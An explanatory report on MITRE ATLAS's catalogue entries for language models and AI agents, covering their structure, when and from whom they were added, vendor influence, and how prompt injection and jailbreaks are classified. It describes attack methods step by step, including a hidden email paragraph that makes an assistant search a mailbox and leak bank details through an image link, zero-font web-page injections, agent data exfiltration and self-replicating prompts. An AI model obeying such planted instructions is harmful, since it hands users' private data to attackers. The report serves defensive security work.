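# MITRE ATLAS entries for language models and AI agents, 2023 to 2025

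## What is MITRE ATLAS, and how can text attack an AI assistant?

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalogue of ways that adversaries attack AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains it and publishes it as a free website and data file. Security teams use it to plan tests of their own systems and to describe attacks in a common vocabulary. MITRE and Microsoft launched the first version in 2020, and according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders, it took its present name in 2021. The early entries dealt mostly with attacks on classifiers and similar models, such as malware altered so that a detector mistakes it for something harmless. Since October 2023 MITRE has also added entries for large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT.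 An adversary may be able to attack these models with well-chosen text alone.

### How MITRE organises the catalogue

ATLAS borrows its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of adversary behaviour against ordinary computer systems. A tactic is the adversary's aim at one stage of an attack, such as Initial Access (getting a foothold in the system) or Exfiltration (getting data out of it). A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and a sub-technique is a narrower variant of a technique. The website shows the tactics as columns of a matrix, with the techniques listed underneath. A technique can appear in more than one column. For example, MITRE lists LLM Jailbreak, the use of a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, under both Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion.

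Version 2026.07 of the data file, MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), has sixteen tactics. Fourteen refer to the ATT&CK tactic of the same name. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are not in ATT&CK and date from May 2021. AI Model Access covers everything from querying a public model to fully knowing its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a stand-in copy of the target model. MITRE placed prompt injection, the main subject of the language-model entries, under a tactic taken from ATT&CK.

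ATT&CK and ATLAS differ in the evidence they use. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations" of adversaries. In a November 2023 fact sheet, MITRE (2023) says ATLAS also draws on realistic demonstrations by security groups and red teams, which attack systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. An attack can therefore enter ATLAS before any criminal has tried it.

A mitigation is a defence, either a general security concept or a class of technology, that MITRE links to the techniques it may hinder. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Injection*, a page on a third-party site that republishes ATLAS data, lists six mitigations for prompt injection, including guardrails (controls that block harmful input), training that steers the model away from unsafe prompts, and logging of what people submit to the model.

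A case study records one incident or research exercise as a series of steps, each tied to a technique. One mentioned in the fact sheet concerns a facial recognition system at a foreign tax authority, where an attack caused losses of more than $77 million. Another concerns MathGPT, an application that used the language model GPT-3 to answer mathematics questions. When MITRE (2023) announced the first language-model entries, it explained that an attacker could use prompt injection to obtain MathGPT's GPT-3 key, which lets its holder run up charges on the owner's account.

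The catalogue had 66 techniques and 33 case studies in its September 2025 data release, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). By the May 2026 release, it had grown to about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders.

### One entry in full: AML.T0051

Version 5.1.0 of the data file, MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, includes edits up to November 2025. Its entry for prompt injection has these fields:

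| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0051 |
| Name | LLM Prompt Injection |
| Tactic | AML.TA0005, Execution |
| Description (shortened) | An adversary crafts input that makes a language model act in unintended ways, often by ignoring its original instructions and following the adversary's |
| Sub-techniques | Direct (AML.T0051.000), Indirect (AML.T0051.001), Triggered (AML.T0051.002) |
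| Created | 25 October 2023 |
| Modified | 5 November 2025 |
| Maturity | demonstrated |

The identifier lets people refer to the same attack even if its name changes. For example, AML.T0053 was once called LLM Plugin Compromise and is now called AI Agent Tool Invocation.

MITRE lists prompt injection only under the Execution tactic, which it defines as running malicious code, though a prompt injection need not contain any code. The classification makes sense if the adversary's sentences are seen as the program and the model as the machine that runs it. The entry's description also says prompt injection may be a way to gain initial access, but MITRE does not list it under that tactic.

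ATLAS distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by how the text reaches the model. In a direct injection, the adversary types it as a user of the model. In an indirect injection, the model takes it in from another source, such as a website or database, during its normal work, and the victim is often the person using the model. In September 2025, MITRE added a Triggered variant for injections set off by a user's action or a system event.

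An entry's created date records when MITRE made the entry, and the public may have seen it later. Reverse Shell (AML.T0072) has a created date of 11 April 2024, but it probably became public about a year later, because its number comes after those of entries dated March 2025 and MITRE's list of updates shows no release in April 2024. MITRE announced the language-model entries on 6 November 2023, only twelve days after the created date for prompt injection.

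The maturity rating states the evidence behind a technique, and MITRE introduced it only in September 2025, so the prompt injection entry went without one for almost two years. It has three values:

- *Feasible*: someone has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: the technique has proved effective in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
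- *Realized*: a threat actor has used the technique in a real-world incident.

The scale ranks kinds of evidence and doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds or how much damage it does. MITRE rates each sub-technique separately, so External Harms is rated realized while one of its variants, Societal Harm, is rated only feasible. Ratings can also change. PromptRiskDB and insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection*, another third-party copy, both showed AML.T0051 as realized in the spring of 2026, which suggests MITRE raised the rating after version 5.1.0.

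### What the model receives

A sentence on a web page can change what an AI assistant does because of how developers put these products together.

A language model takes in a sequence of text and produces a continuation, one fragment at a time. Between one reply and the next it keeps nothing. An assistant is therefore largely an ordinary program wrapped around a model. Before each reply the program gathers all the text that the model is to see, called the context, and sends it over in one piece. In a workplace assistant the context typically has these parts:

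- the system prompt, in which the operator of the product sets out the assistant's role and its rules;
- the user's message, together with the conversation so far;
- retrieved documents, which the program finds by searching a collection for passages relevant to the query (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG);
- memory, meaning notes that the program saved in earlier sessions;
- tool results.

A tool is a function that the model can call, such as sending an email or searching files. To call one, the model writes a request in an agreed format, naming the tool and the values to use. The program, rather than the model, runs the function with whatever permissions the user or the operator has granted. It then adds the output to the context and sends the whole context to the model again. In an agent, this cycle repeats, with the model choosing the next tool each time until the task is done. Early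 ChatGPT tools were called plugins. Many products now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside tools and data. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) argue in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that agents are a distinct security problem because they take decisions and act across several environments with less human oversight.

The model thus receives the operator's rules, the user's question and a stranger's web page as one stream of text. Developers try to distinguish the parts by putting reserved markers or headings between them, and by training models to give the system prompt precedence over the user, and the user precedence over a document. This lowers the success rate of attacks. But the model learns this precedence from training examples, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

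Database software long had a similar flaw, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the user's data through separate channels, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models can't use this fix because they have no separate channel for data.

The boundary is hard to enforce for two more reasons. First, an attacker who knows the markers can imitate them. MITRE's sub-technique Special Character Sets (AML.T0069.000) covers finding out which delimiters an application places between retrieved text and the user's prompt. The program can strip out reserved markers, but it cannot easily strip out a plain English sentence such as "The document ends here, and the user's new request follows." Second, instructions in documents are often legitimate. If a colleague asks by email for the figures by Friday, the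 user may well want the assistant to act on that, so a filter that deleted every instruction would make the assistant much less useful.

### An email with hidden instructions

In this invented example, Dana buys timber for a furniture maker. Her company has given her an assistant that can read and search her mailbox, open web pages, send email, and retrieve passages from a folder she shares with suppliers. It also stores her preferences in memory.

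An attacker sends Dana an email about a delayed delivery. The email has a paragraph below the signature, in white text on a white background, addressed to AI assistants. It instructs them to search the mailbox for the latest message containing bank details, then end their summary with an image whose web address is the attacker's site followed by those details. Dana sees only the note about the delivery. MITRE calls hiding text this way LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068).

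Dana asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The model requests the mailbox tool, and the program returns the text of the email without its colours, so the white paragraph looks like any other. This is the indirect injection (AML.T0051.001). The model may ignore the paragraph. If it follows the paragraph, it requests a mailbox search, which the program runs because Dana's permissions allow it (AI Agent Tool Invocation, AML.T0053). The search adds the bank details to the context.

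The model then writes an accurate summary with an image link at the end. Dana's chat window automatically tries to load the image, which sends the link's full address, including the bank details, to the attacker's server. Dana hasn't clicked on anything, and at most she notices a broken image. MITRE lists inducing a model to give away sensitive information as LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057).

The body of the email was the way in. But the mailbox search opened another, because other people wrote most of the messages it can return. Dana's assistant has several more points where untrusted text enters:

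- a price list that a supplier has put in the shared folder, from which the program retrieves passages;
- any web page that the assistant opens;
- the description of a third-party tool, which the program adds to the context so that the model knows how to call it;
- a passage that Dana copies from somewhere else and pastes into her own message.

An attack can also enter later conversations through the assistant's memory. If the hidden paragraph had got the assistant to save a note, the program would have put that note into the context of those conversations, even after Dana had deleted the email.

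The exit in this case was the image, which is easy to overlook because displaying a picture does not look like sending data. An ordinary link also works if Dana clicks on it. The email tool can send the bank details directly, and the web tool can request an address that contains them without displaying a picture. If the assistant could write to the shared folder, a supplier could read the details there. When the attacker is the person chatting, as with a public customer service bot, the reply itself is an exit.

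Real products have had the same weaknesses. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a list of security risks from the software security non-profit OWASP, includes the image trick as an example scenario, with a web page in place of the email. The Copilot Studio case study in ATLAS, as reproduced by PromptRiskDB, is even closer to Dana's case. Researchers at the security company Zenity used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a customer service agent that monitored an inbox, looked up each customer's history and forwarded the request to a consultant. They used prompt injections to learn which data sources and tools the agent had, then wrote a prompt that retrieved private customer records and sent them out through the agent's email tool. Microsoft fixed the problem and the researchers' prompts stopped working, but other prompts may still work, according to the case study.

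That exercise dates from June 2025, but the basic attack is older. In the ChatGPT plugin case from MITRE's November 2023 announcement, a malicious website took control of a chat session and extracted the conversation history. Over the next two years, companies connected their assistants to more documents and tools and gave them longer memories, and researchers kept publishing exploits against them. The lag between the first public demonstration of an attack on a deployed product and the ATLAS entry that describes it measures how well the catalogue kept pace.

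## When were the language-model and agent entries added, and who supplied them?

MITRE added the language-model and agent entries in five main batches between October 2023 and November 2025. It prepared the first with Microsoft. Much of the material for two later batches came from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* and a later Zenity announcement about agents describe the company's contributions. A smaller share came through Secure AI, a project in which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense works with banks, security firms and other companies. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) reports the project's first results.

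The table below uses the created dates in version 5.1.0 of MITRE's data file and omits the prefix AML from identifiers. The file doesn't list who supplied each technique. Where no announcement identifies the supplier either, the last column lists people whose case studies use the new techniques. This is only a rough guide, since MITRE may have written a technique first and found the example afterwards.

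| Created date | Entries | Source of the material |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2023 | T0051 to T0057, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and plugin abuse; the tactics Privilege Escalation and Credential Access | MITRE and Microsoft, with feedback from other organisations |
| 11 April 2024 | Reverse Shell (T0072) and Container Registry (T0010.004); the tactic Command and Control. None is specific to language models | MITRE names no supplier |
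| 12 March 2025 | T0058 to T0071, including the poisoning of retrieved documents | Zenity (T0064 to T0071); Secure AI (T0059, T0060 and T0062) |
| 9 to 16 April 2025 | T0073 to T0079, including data theft through images (T0077) | MITRE names no supplier; case studies by Embrace the Red, Sysdig, ReversingLabs and others |
| 30 September 2025 | T0080 to T0086 with seven sub-techniques, all on agents and the data they can reach | Zenity |
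| 27 October to 5 November 2025 | T0087 to T0095 and the Triggered variant of prompt injection (T0051.002); the tactic Lateral Movement | MITRE names no supplier; case studies by Lumia Security, Embrace the Red, Cato Networks and others |

### The batches one by one

When MITRE and Microsoft announced the first batch of entries, they linked it to three exercises from 2023, none of which Microsoft had carried out. Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp attacked MathGPT, Mithril Security produced a doctored model called PoisonGPT, and the security researcher Johann Rehberger published the ChatGPT plugin attack on his blog, Embrace the Red.

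Two of these exercises help explain which tactics MITRE added that day. MITRE files Stumpp's extraction of the GPT-3 key from MathGPT under Credential Access. In the ChatGPT exercise, a web page could make the model call a second plugin the user had not asked for, and MITRE files this under Privilege Escalation. The announcement doesn't specify which of the seven techniques Microsoft helped write.

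Eight of the fourteen techniques added in March 2025, along with four sub-techniques, match a list that Zenity Labs published. All eight techniques come from one exercise in August 2024, in which Zenity's researchers emailed false bank details to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and documents. Copilot presented the details as a trustworthy answer. MITRE's record of the exercise has fourteen steps, nine of which use entries from Zenity's list.

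The other six techniques in that batch have mixed origins. Three match techniques that Secure AI had already reported. LLM Prompt Self-Replication (T0061) appears in a single case study, the Morris II worm. In that study, the researchers Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi wrote an email that made an AI assistant copy the malicious text into its replies. Publish Poisoned Models (T0058) fits PoisonGPT, among others. Discover AI Model Outputs (T0063) is not specific to language models, and MITRE uses it for a 2019 attack on an email filter.

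The April 2025 batch mostly covers ordinary intrusion and malicious model files. Only two of its techniques deal directly with language models: LLM Response Rendering (T0077), which covers the image trick, and Drive-by Compromise (T0078), which covers web pages containing prompt injections. Five of the seven techniques from T0073 to T0079 reference a counterpart in ATT&CK.

The September 2025 batch has the clearest origin. Zenity names fourteen techniques and sub-techniques that it developed with MITRE, the same fourteen dated 30 September 2025 in the data file. They cover tampering with an agent's memory or configuration, finding out what tools it has, collecting data through those tools and sending it out.

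Most of the last batch of entries describes steps from a few exercises. Lumia Security showed that an attacker who already controls a computer can read a user's login token from the memory of an AI desktop application and use it to enter the user's account. MITRE created the Lateral Movement tactic on 27 October 2025, and in version 5.1.0 the only case-study step under it is Lumia's use of the stolen token. Four new techniques from the same day also describe steps in Lumia's attack. Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (T0094) comes from a Google Gemini exercise published on Embrace the Red. Only the case study from Cato Networks, a network security company, uses Search Open Websites/Domains (T0095).

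Some of these dates are slightly unreliable. The file lists Gather Victim Identity Information (T0087) as created on 31 October 2025 but last modified four days earlier. An error of a few days makes little difference to a lag measured in months, but the 2024 entries raise a larger problem.

### What MITRE added in 2024

Going by the data file alone, MITRE added no language-model technique between the first two batches, dated 25 October 2023 and 12 March 2025, a gap of more than sixteen months. T0058 comes directly after T0057 in the file, and the only techniques with created dates in between, Reverse Shell and Container Registry, do not concern language models.

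On 30 September 2024, Colter and colleagues reported that MITRE had added four techniques to the matrix. Two of them, Discover LLM Hallucinations and Publish Hallucinated Entities, concern language models. They describe an attack that exploits the tendency of models to recommend software packages that don't exist. The attacker asks a model for recommendations, notes an invented name, and publishes a malicious package under it. Anyone who later follows the same recommendation installs the attacker's code. The case study credits two security companies, Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security. The researchers uploaded an empty package under one such name and recorded more than 30,000 downloads.

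The data file dates all four techniques 12 March 2025, over five months after the announcement. MITRE may have given them new dates when it reissued the data, or it may have announced them before adding them to the catalogue. At least one entry's name changed in between, from "Erode Database Integrity" in the announcement to "Erode Dataset Integrity" in the file.

If the September 2024 date is right, the gap between additions of language-model techniques was about eleven months, not over sixteen. With either date, MITRE added no technique for prompt injection, jailbreaks, tool abuse or poisoned documents between October 2023 and March 2025.

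MITRE's September 2024 announcement lists five new mitigations: guardrails, safety training, logging, guidelines placed between the user's input and the model, and an AI bill of materials (an inventory of the models and components in a system). All but the last relate to prompt injection. At the end of 2024, ATLAS therefore had more advice on stopping prompt injection than a year before, but no more detailed description of how these attacks work.

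### How material gets into the catalogue

Anyone can propose an entry. In 2023 MITRE pointed contributors to a public GitHub page and Slack channel, and said that well over 100 organisations were collaborating. Cunningham and Dotter report that the Secure AI project has since built new forms and workflows for proposing techniques, mitigations and case studies. Neither account gives criteria for accepting a proposal. MITRE appears to make the final decision, since Zenity Labs writes that the rest of its matrix "will also be considered for incorporation".

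In September 2024, MITRE opened a separate website, AI Incident Sharing, for incidents that companies would rather not publish. Trusted contributors submit reports there and receive anonymised reports from others. Colter and colleagues compare it to CVE, MITRE's public list of software vulnerabilities, but only a restricted group can read the incident reports.

ATT&CK is another source of ATLAS entries. Colter and colleagues write that ATLAS will update whenever ATT&CK releases a new version. Many recent techniques, including five of the nine from T0087 to T0095, are ATT&CK techniques that MITRE has rewritten for AI systems. Process Discovery and OS Credential Dumping are two of the five.

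The Secure AI project began in 2024 with fifteen partners. Cunningham and Dotter thank sixteen partners for the phase that ended with the April 2026 updates, and ten of those organisations were among the original fifteen.

| Kind of organisation | On both lists | 2024 only | 2026 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security companies | AttackIQ, CrowdStrike | BlueRock, Cato Networks, HiddenLayer | Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet |
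| Banks and financial bodies | Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Standard Chartered | FS-ISAC | Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank |
| Technology, telecoms and consulting | Booz Allen Hamilton, Fujitsu, Microsoft, Verizon Business | Intel | Sopra Steria |
| Health care and industry | HCA Healthcare | none | Siemens |

Colter and colleagues credit several members with particular material:

- Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy with many US government clients, gathered evidence on membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data.
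- Standard Chartered, a bank, helped to identify the risk that attackers remove the safety training from a model whose weights they can edit.
- Verizon Business, a telecoms provider, showed the work of an X user called Pliny the Prompter, who regularly posts jailbreaks for the newest models.
- Intel, a chip maker, argued for logging access to models, which became one of the five mitigations.
- HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI models, had researchers who hid ransomware inside an image recognition model.

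Most of this illustrated existing entries or suggested topics for later ones. The four techniques that the project reported adding in 2024 came from its research on case studies, and the hallucination case came from two companies outside the project. By 2026, according to Cunningham and Dotter, the project had helped to develop or expand more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies. They don't list these entries, and the counts probably include some that others also worked on, so they can't be compared directly with Zenity's.

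Zenity appears on neither membership list. In October 2024 it published the GenAI Attacks Matrix, an open-source catalogue built on top of ATLAS. MITRE then adapted techniques from that catalogue for ATLAS, changing "Citation Manipulation" to "Citations", for example. By September 2025 Zenity was drawing on the AI Agents Attack Matrix, a successor or sister project. The arrangement saved MITRE a good deal of work because Zenity had already divided its attacks into techniques using ATLAS's structure.

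The two main contributors, Zenity and Microsoft, both sell products in the area they helped to describe. Zenity sells security for AI agents, and its announcement of the agent techniques ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. The company also gives away tools for finding weaknesses in agent platforms. Microsoft sells Copilot assistants, cloud services on which other companies run models, and security software. When Zenity showed its attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft said it was investigating and pointed customers to its own security products. In earlier years, Microsoft had also supplied evidence of weaknesses in its own systems, including red team attacks on an internal Azure service and on a new product for running AI outside the cloud.

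### Do the vendors shape the catalogue?

A company that finds an attack, gets it into a public catalogue and sells the defence has an interest in what the catalogue contains. It also chooses which products to attack. Even if every finding is correct, the catalogue could end up with detailed entries for attacks on the few products that security companies like to study, and only outlines of other attacks.

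The data file has 42 case studies up to November 2025, and 16 of them concern large language models. The 16 exclude the abuse of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and the copying of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, because both predate the products that the new entries address.

| Who carried out or reported the attack | Case studies | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Embrace the Red (independent blog) | 4 | ChatGPT (twice), Google Bard, Google Gemini |
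| Zenity (vendor) | 2 | Microsoft 365 Copilot; an agent built in Copilot Studio |
| Cato Networks (vendor) | 1 | Atlassian's Jira Service Management |
| Lumia Security (vendor) | 1 | Desktop applications of Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Mithril Security (vendor) | 1 | Users of the Hugging Face model library |
| Pillar Security (vendor) | 1 | The coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot |
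| PromptArmor (vendor) | 1 | Slack AI |
| Sysdig (vendor) | 1 | Language models on cloud services |
| Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security (vendors) | 1 | ChatGPT users |
| Kai Greshake, Saarland University | 1 | Microsoft Bing Chat |
| Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp | 1 | MathGPT |
| Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi | 1 | An email assistant with document retrieval |

Security vendors supplied nine of the 16 entries. Copilot products are the only target in two entries, both by Zenity, and one of several targets in two more. A fifth entry involves another Microsoft assistant, Bing Chat. ChatGPT or its users are the target in four entries as well, so Copilot doesn't stand out. There is also no sign that Microsoft's partnership with MITRE kept its products out of the catalogue.

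Vendors may be supplying a growing share of the language-model case studies, although the numbers are small. MITRE counted 33 case studies in September 2025, so those numbered CS0033 and above were probably added later. Vendors supplied four of the nine earlier language-model cases and five of the seven later ones.

Vendor influence is easier to see in the techniques. MITRE numbered 45 techniques from T0051 to T0095, many of them unrelated to language models, and Zenity contributed to 15. Eight of those 15 came from a single attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. If Zenity had studied a different assistant, the March 2025 batch might have had different entries.

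In version 5.1.0, ten of Zenity's 15 techniques appear in case studies by other people. For example, Pillar Security's attack on coding assistants used Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081), and PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI used RAG Poisoning (T0070) and RAG Credential Harvesting (T0082). Four techniques are supported only by Zenity's own exercises: Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (T0064), Discover LLM System Information (T0069), False RAG Entry Injection (T0071) and Discover AI Agent Configuration (T0084). Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (T0083) has no case study, and MITRE rates it only "feasible".

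This is fairly good evidence that most of Zenity's techniques describe general weaknesses. It would be stronger if the other cases had come first. Judging by their numbering, the cases that support the September 2025 techniques were added to ATLAS after the techniques, and people looking for examples of an existing category tend to find them. Still, separate teams carried out the attacks on separate products.

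Submission to ATLAS is open and the evidence is public, which has broadened the range of contributors. Embrace the Red is the largest single source of language-model case studies, with twice as many as Zenity, and Stumpp and Greshake contributed without the backing of a security company. Zenity's matrix is also open source, so outsiders can contribute to the material before it reaches MITRE. But open submission can let in other views without making the contributions balanced, because proposals take time to write and security companies can pay people to write them.

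Most of the vendor cases also lack public evidence from anyone but the vendor. Fifteen of the 16 cases cite at least one published reference, the exception being Lumia's, but five of the nine vendor cases cite only the vendor's own posts. Three cite an outside source, such as a news article or an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Readers can therefore check what the vendor claims, and sometimes repeat the attack if the product hasn't changed, but they will seldom find that anyone else has done so.

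In its case study of Lumia's attack, MITRE notes that Anthropic and OpenAI closed the report as informational and that Microsoft did not think the attack crossed a security boundary. Anthropic's reason was that the attacker must already be on the victim's computer. MITRE included the attack anyway, which is defensible because ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do, and an adversary may well start from a computer he already controls. An entry in ATLAS therefore doesn't show that the product's maker accepts there is a flaw.

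LLM Jailbreak (T0054), which no vendor developed further, is the clearest sign of uneven attention. ATLAS added eight techniques from Zenity's attack on Copilot, including separate entries for finding a model's delimiters and for forging its citations, but it covers all jailbreaking methods in this single entry. Verizon Business brought Secure AI a repository of jailbreaking methods in 2024, yet in November 2025 the entry still had its October 2023 text and no sub-techniques.

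## How does ATLAS describe prompt injection and jailbreaks?

MITRE divides an attack like the one on Dana's assistant among ten entries. LLM Prompt Injection (T0051) covers the point where the model follows the adversary's text, and LLM Jailbreak (T0054) covers prompts that free a model from its restrictions. The other eight cover what the adversary does before and after: learning how the system works, writing the text, hiding it, delivering it, making it copy itself, and getting the model to give away data. The table lists all ten in roughly the order an adversary would use them, with tactics, ratings and mitigations from version 5.1.0 of MITRE's data file.

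| Entry | Tactic | Maturity | Mitigations linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover LLM System Information (T0069) | Discovery | demonstrated | 0 |
| Extract LLM System Prompt (T0056) | Exfiltration | feasible | 3 |
| LLM Prompt Crafting (T0065) | Resource Development | demonstrated | 0 |
| LLM Prompt Obfuscation (T0068) | Defense Evasion | demonstrated | 0 |
| Drive-by Compromise (T0078) | Initial Access | demonstrated | 0 |
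| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093) | Initial Access, Persistence | demonstrated | 0 |
| LLM Prompt Injection (T0051) | Execution | demonstrated | 4 |
| LLM Jailbreak (T0054) | Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion | demonstrated | 3 |
| LLM Prompt Self-Replication (T0061) | Persistence | demonstrated | 0 |
| LLM Data Leakage (T0057) | Exfiltration | demonstrated | 3 |

### Direct, indirect and triggered injection

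In a direct injection (T0051.000), the adversary is a user of the model. According to MITRE, the adversary may want to gain a foothold in the system behind the model, as in the theft of MathGPT's key, or to misuse the model itself, for example to produce harmful content. OWASP's definition also includes accidents, in which a user's innocent input changes the model's behaviour. MITRE leaves accidents out, which makes sense in a catalogue of adversary behaviour.

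In an indirect injection (T0051.001), the instructions come from a website, database or other outside source. MITRE's definition covers multimedia as well as text, so an image can also carry them. However the instructions arrive, they can keep influencing the model for the rest of the session because they stay in the context.

MITRE dates the Triggered variant (T0051.002) 4 November 2025. In this variant, a user's action or an event in the victim's environment activates text that the adversary may have planted long before. The usual target is an agent that starts work by itself, for instance whenever an email arrives. Direct and Indirect describe how the text reaches the model, while Triggered describes what makes the model read it, so one attack can be both indirect and triggered. Zenity's attack on the Copilot Studio agent was both, because the text came by email and the email's arrival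 activated the agent. But each step of a case study lists only one technique, and MITRE chose Indirect. Version 5.1.0 rates Triggered as only "feasible", although Zenity's exercise seems to justify "demonstrated".

Comparing injected text to a program explains the Execution label, but the comparison doesn't always hold. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), text becomes an effective control program when an application both reads it and acts on the model's output. If nothing acts on the output, an injection only changes words on a screen, and the adversary then has to persuade the person reading them.

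In the best-known early demonstration, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Kai Greshake of Saarland University and colleagues presented indirect injection as a new kind of attack. They sorted the possible variants into a taxonomy and tried some of them on applications they had built and on real products, including Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat. Bing Chat could read the web pages open in a user's browser if the user allowed it.

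In the demonstration described by MITRE's case study, the researchers made a web page containing instructions in font size zero, which a person can't see but the model still receives. A user opened the page in Microsoft's Edge browser and chatted with Bing Chat, without having to ask about the page. The hidden text made the chatbot talk like a pirate, coax the user into giving personal details such as a name, and encourage the user to click a link whose address contained those details. Clicking the link would have sent the details to the attacker.

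The demonstration worked, but the victim had to both supply the details and click. The pirate voice was presumably meant to make the takeover obvious to an audience, and a real attacker would leave it out. In its May 2023 attack on ChatGPT plugins, Embrace the Red removed the need for a click by using an image that loaded automatically.

### Cases that don't fit their labels

MITRE does not always apply its definitions of Direct and Indirect consistently. Up to November 2025, ATLAS has eleven case studies in which a model takes in the adversary's text from a web page, email, document, message, ticket or file. MITRE labels the injection Indirect in eight of them and Direct in three. The five newest show the problem best:

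| Case study | Target | Where the adversary put the text | MITRE's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS0037 | Copilot Studio agent | An email | Indirect |
| CS0038 | Google Gemini | An email | Direct |
| CS0039 | Jira Service Management | A support ticket | Direct |
| CS0040 | ChatGPT's memory | A shared Google Doc | Indirect |
| CS0041 | Cursor and GitHub Copilot | A shared rules file | Direct |

The victims in the cases marked Direct were the people using the models: someone asking Gemini about an email, a support engineer working on a ticket, and a developer with a coding assistant. The adversary never used the victim's model, so MITRE's definition of Direct does not fit.

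The Direct labels are probably mistakes. MITRE may have chosen Direct for the Gemini and support engineer cases because the users had asked the model to deal with the item that held the malicious text, which made the injection look like part of the request. But the user in the ChatGPT case also referred to the document that held the text, and MITRE labelled that case Indirect. The rules file has the best claim to the Direct label, since a coding assistant reads such a file as instructions from its own user, but MITRE's definition depends on who submits the text, not on how much authority the model gives it. MITRE applied the distinction carefully in an earlier case study, on the Morris II worm. It used Direct for the prompts that the researchers tried out on a public model and Indirect for the victim's assistant retrieving their email.

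A defender who collects the indirect cases by identifier gets eight of the eleven and misses an email attack on one of the most widely used assistants. After an incident labelled as direct injection, an investigator would look for a malicious user, which in the Jira case would lead to an innocent support engineer.

Mislabelled cases could also distort the two variants' maturity ratings. PromptRiskDB's *Direct* lists that variant as realized, while PromptRiskDB's *Indirect* still lists the other as demonstrated. If MITRE filed a real attack by email or ticket under Direct, the attack would count as evidence for the wrong variant. It is unclear whether this has happened, because the copies on PromptRiskDB don't identify the incident behind the higher rating.

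### What MITRE means by a jailbreak

MITRE defines a jailbreak as a prompt injection that puts a model into a state in which it "will freely respond to any user input". This definition makes jailbreaking all or nothing, but in practice a jailbreak may get a model to answer one kind of request while it still refuses others. MITRE also applies the term more loosely than it defines it. In the rules file case, it classifies one step as LLM Jailbreak because the hidden text presented a malicious script as company security policy. That gave the coding assistant a plausible reason for one harmful action, but nothing in the case study suggests that the assistant would then have responded freely to any input.

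MITRE lists jailbreaks under two tactics, one of which is Privilege Escalation. It defines that tactic as an attempt to gain higher-level permissions, and its examples are computer accounts, such as an administrator's. A jailbreak gives the user answers that the provider meant to withhold, which resembles gaining a higher permission. But it doesn't change the model's account, so a jailbroken chatbot can't open a file that it couldn't open before.

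The comparison is literally true when the only thing protecting some data is that the model follows its instructions. Suppose a shop's chatbot can look up any order, and its system prompt tells it to discuss only the customer's own. A customer who gets it to ignore that rule can read other people's orders. The remedy is to limit the chatbot's lookup tool to the current customer's orders, so that the customer's privileges no longer depend on whether the model follows its instructions.

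Defense Evasion is a looser fit. MITRE defines this tactic as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, such as malware detectors. The definition fits a prompt that gets past a classifier checking inputs for dangerous requests. It fits less well when a prompt persuades the model not to refuse, because a model that refuses is declining a task and has not necessarily detected an intruder. Both readings make sense only if the model's restrictions count as a security control, and this categorization at least encourages security teams to treat them as one that can fail.

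### Is a jailbreak a kind of prompt injection?

MITRE and OWASP class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, and others distinguish the two. Willison uses prompt injection to mean an attack on an application that combines a developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text, and jailbreaking to mean an attack on the safety restrictions built into the model.

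Someone who persuades a bare model, with no application around it, to explain how to make a weapon has jailbroken it. Willison's definition doesn't count this as prompt injection, because there was no developer's instruction to override and no third party's text. MITRE's definition counts it as direct injection, because an adversary used the model to generate harmful content. The email to Dana, by contrast, contained instructions for the assistant to search a mailbox and put an image in a summary. Neither request is dangerous, so the attack could succeed without the model breaking any safety rule.

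Jailbreaks and prompt injections need different defences. A jailbreak is a request that the model should refuse from anyone, so training the model to recognise such requests helps. An injected instruction may be ordinary and wrong only because of who gave it, so a model that refused every dangerous request would still follow an injected instruction to search the mailbox. OWASP puts both attacks in one category, but it recommends safeguards in system prompts and input handling against injection and says that preventing jailbreaks takes continued updates to the model's training.

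In version 5.1.0, MITRE gives nearly the same advice for prompt injection and jailbreaks. It links guardrails, guidelines and training (which it calls model alignment) to both entries, and adds logging for prompt injection. The notes on guidelines and training are identical for both. In one of them, MITRE recommends telling the model to refuse "unsafe inputs", which is sound advice against jailbreaks but would have done little to help Dana.

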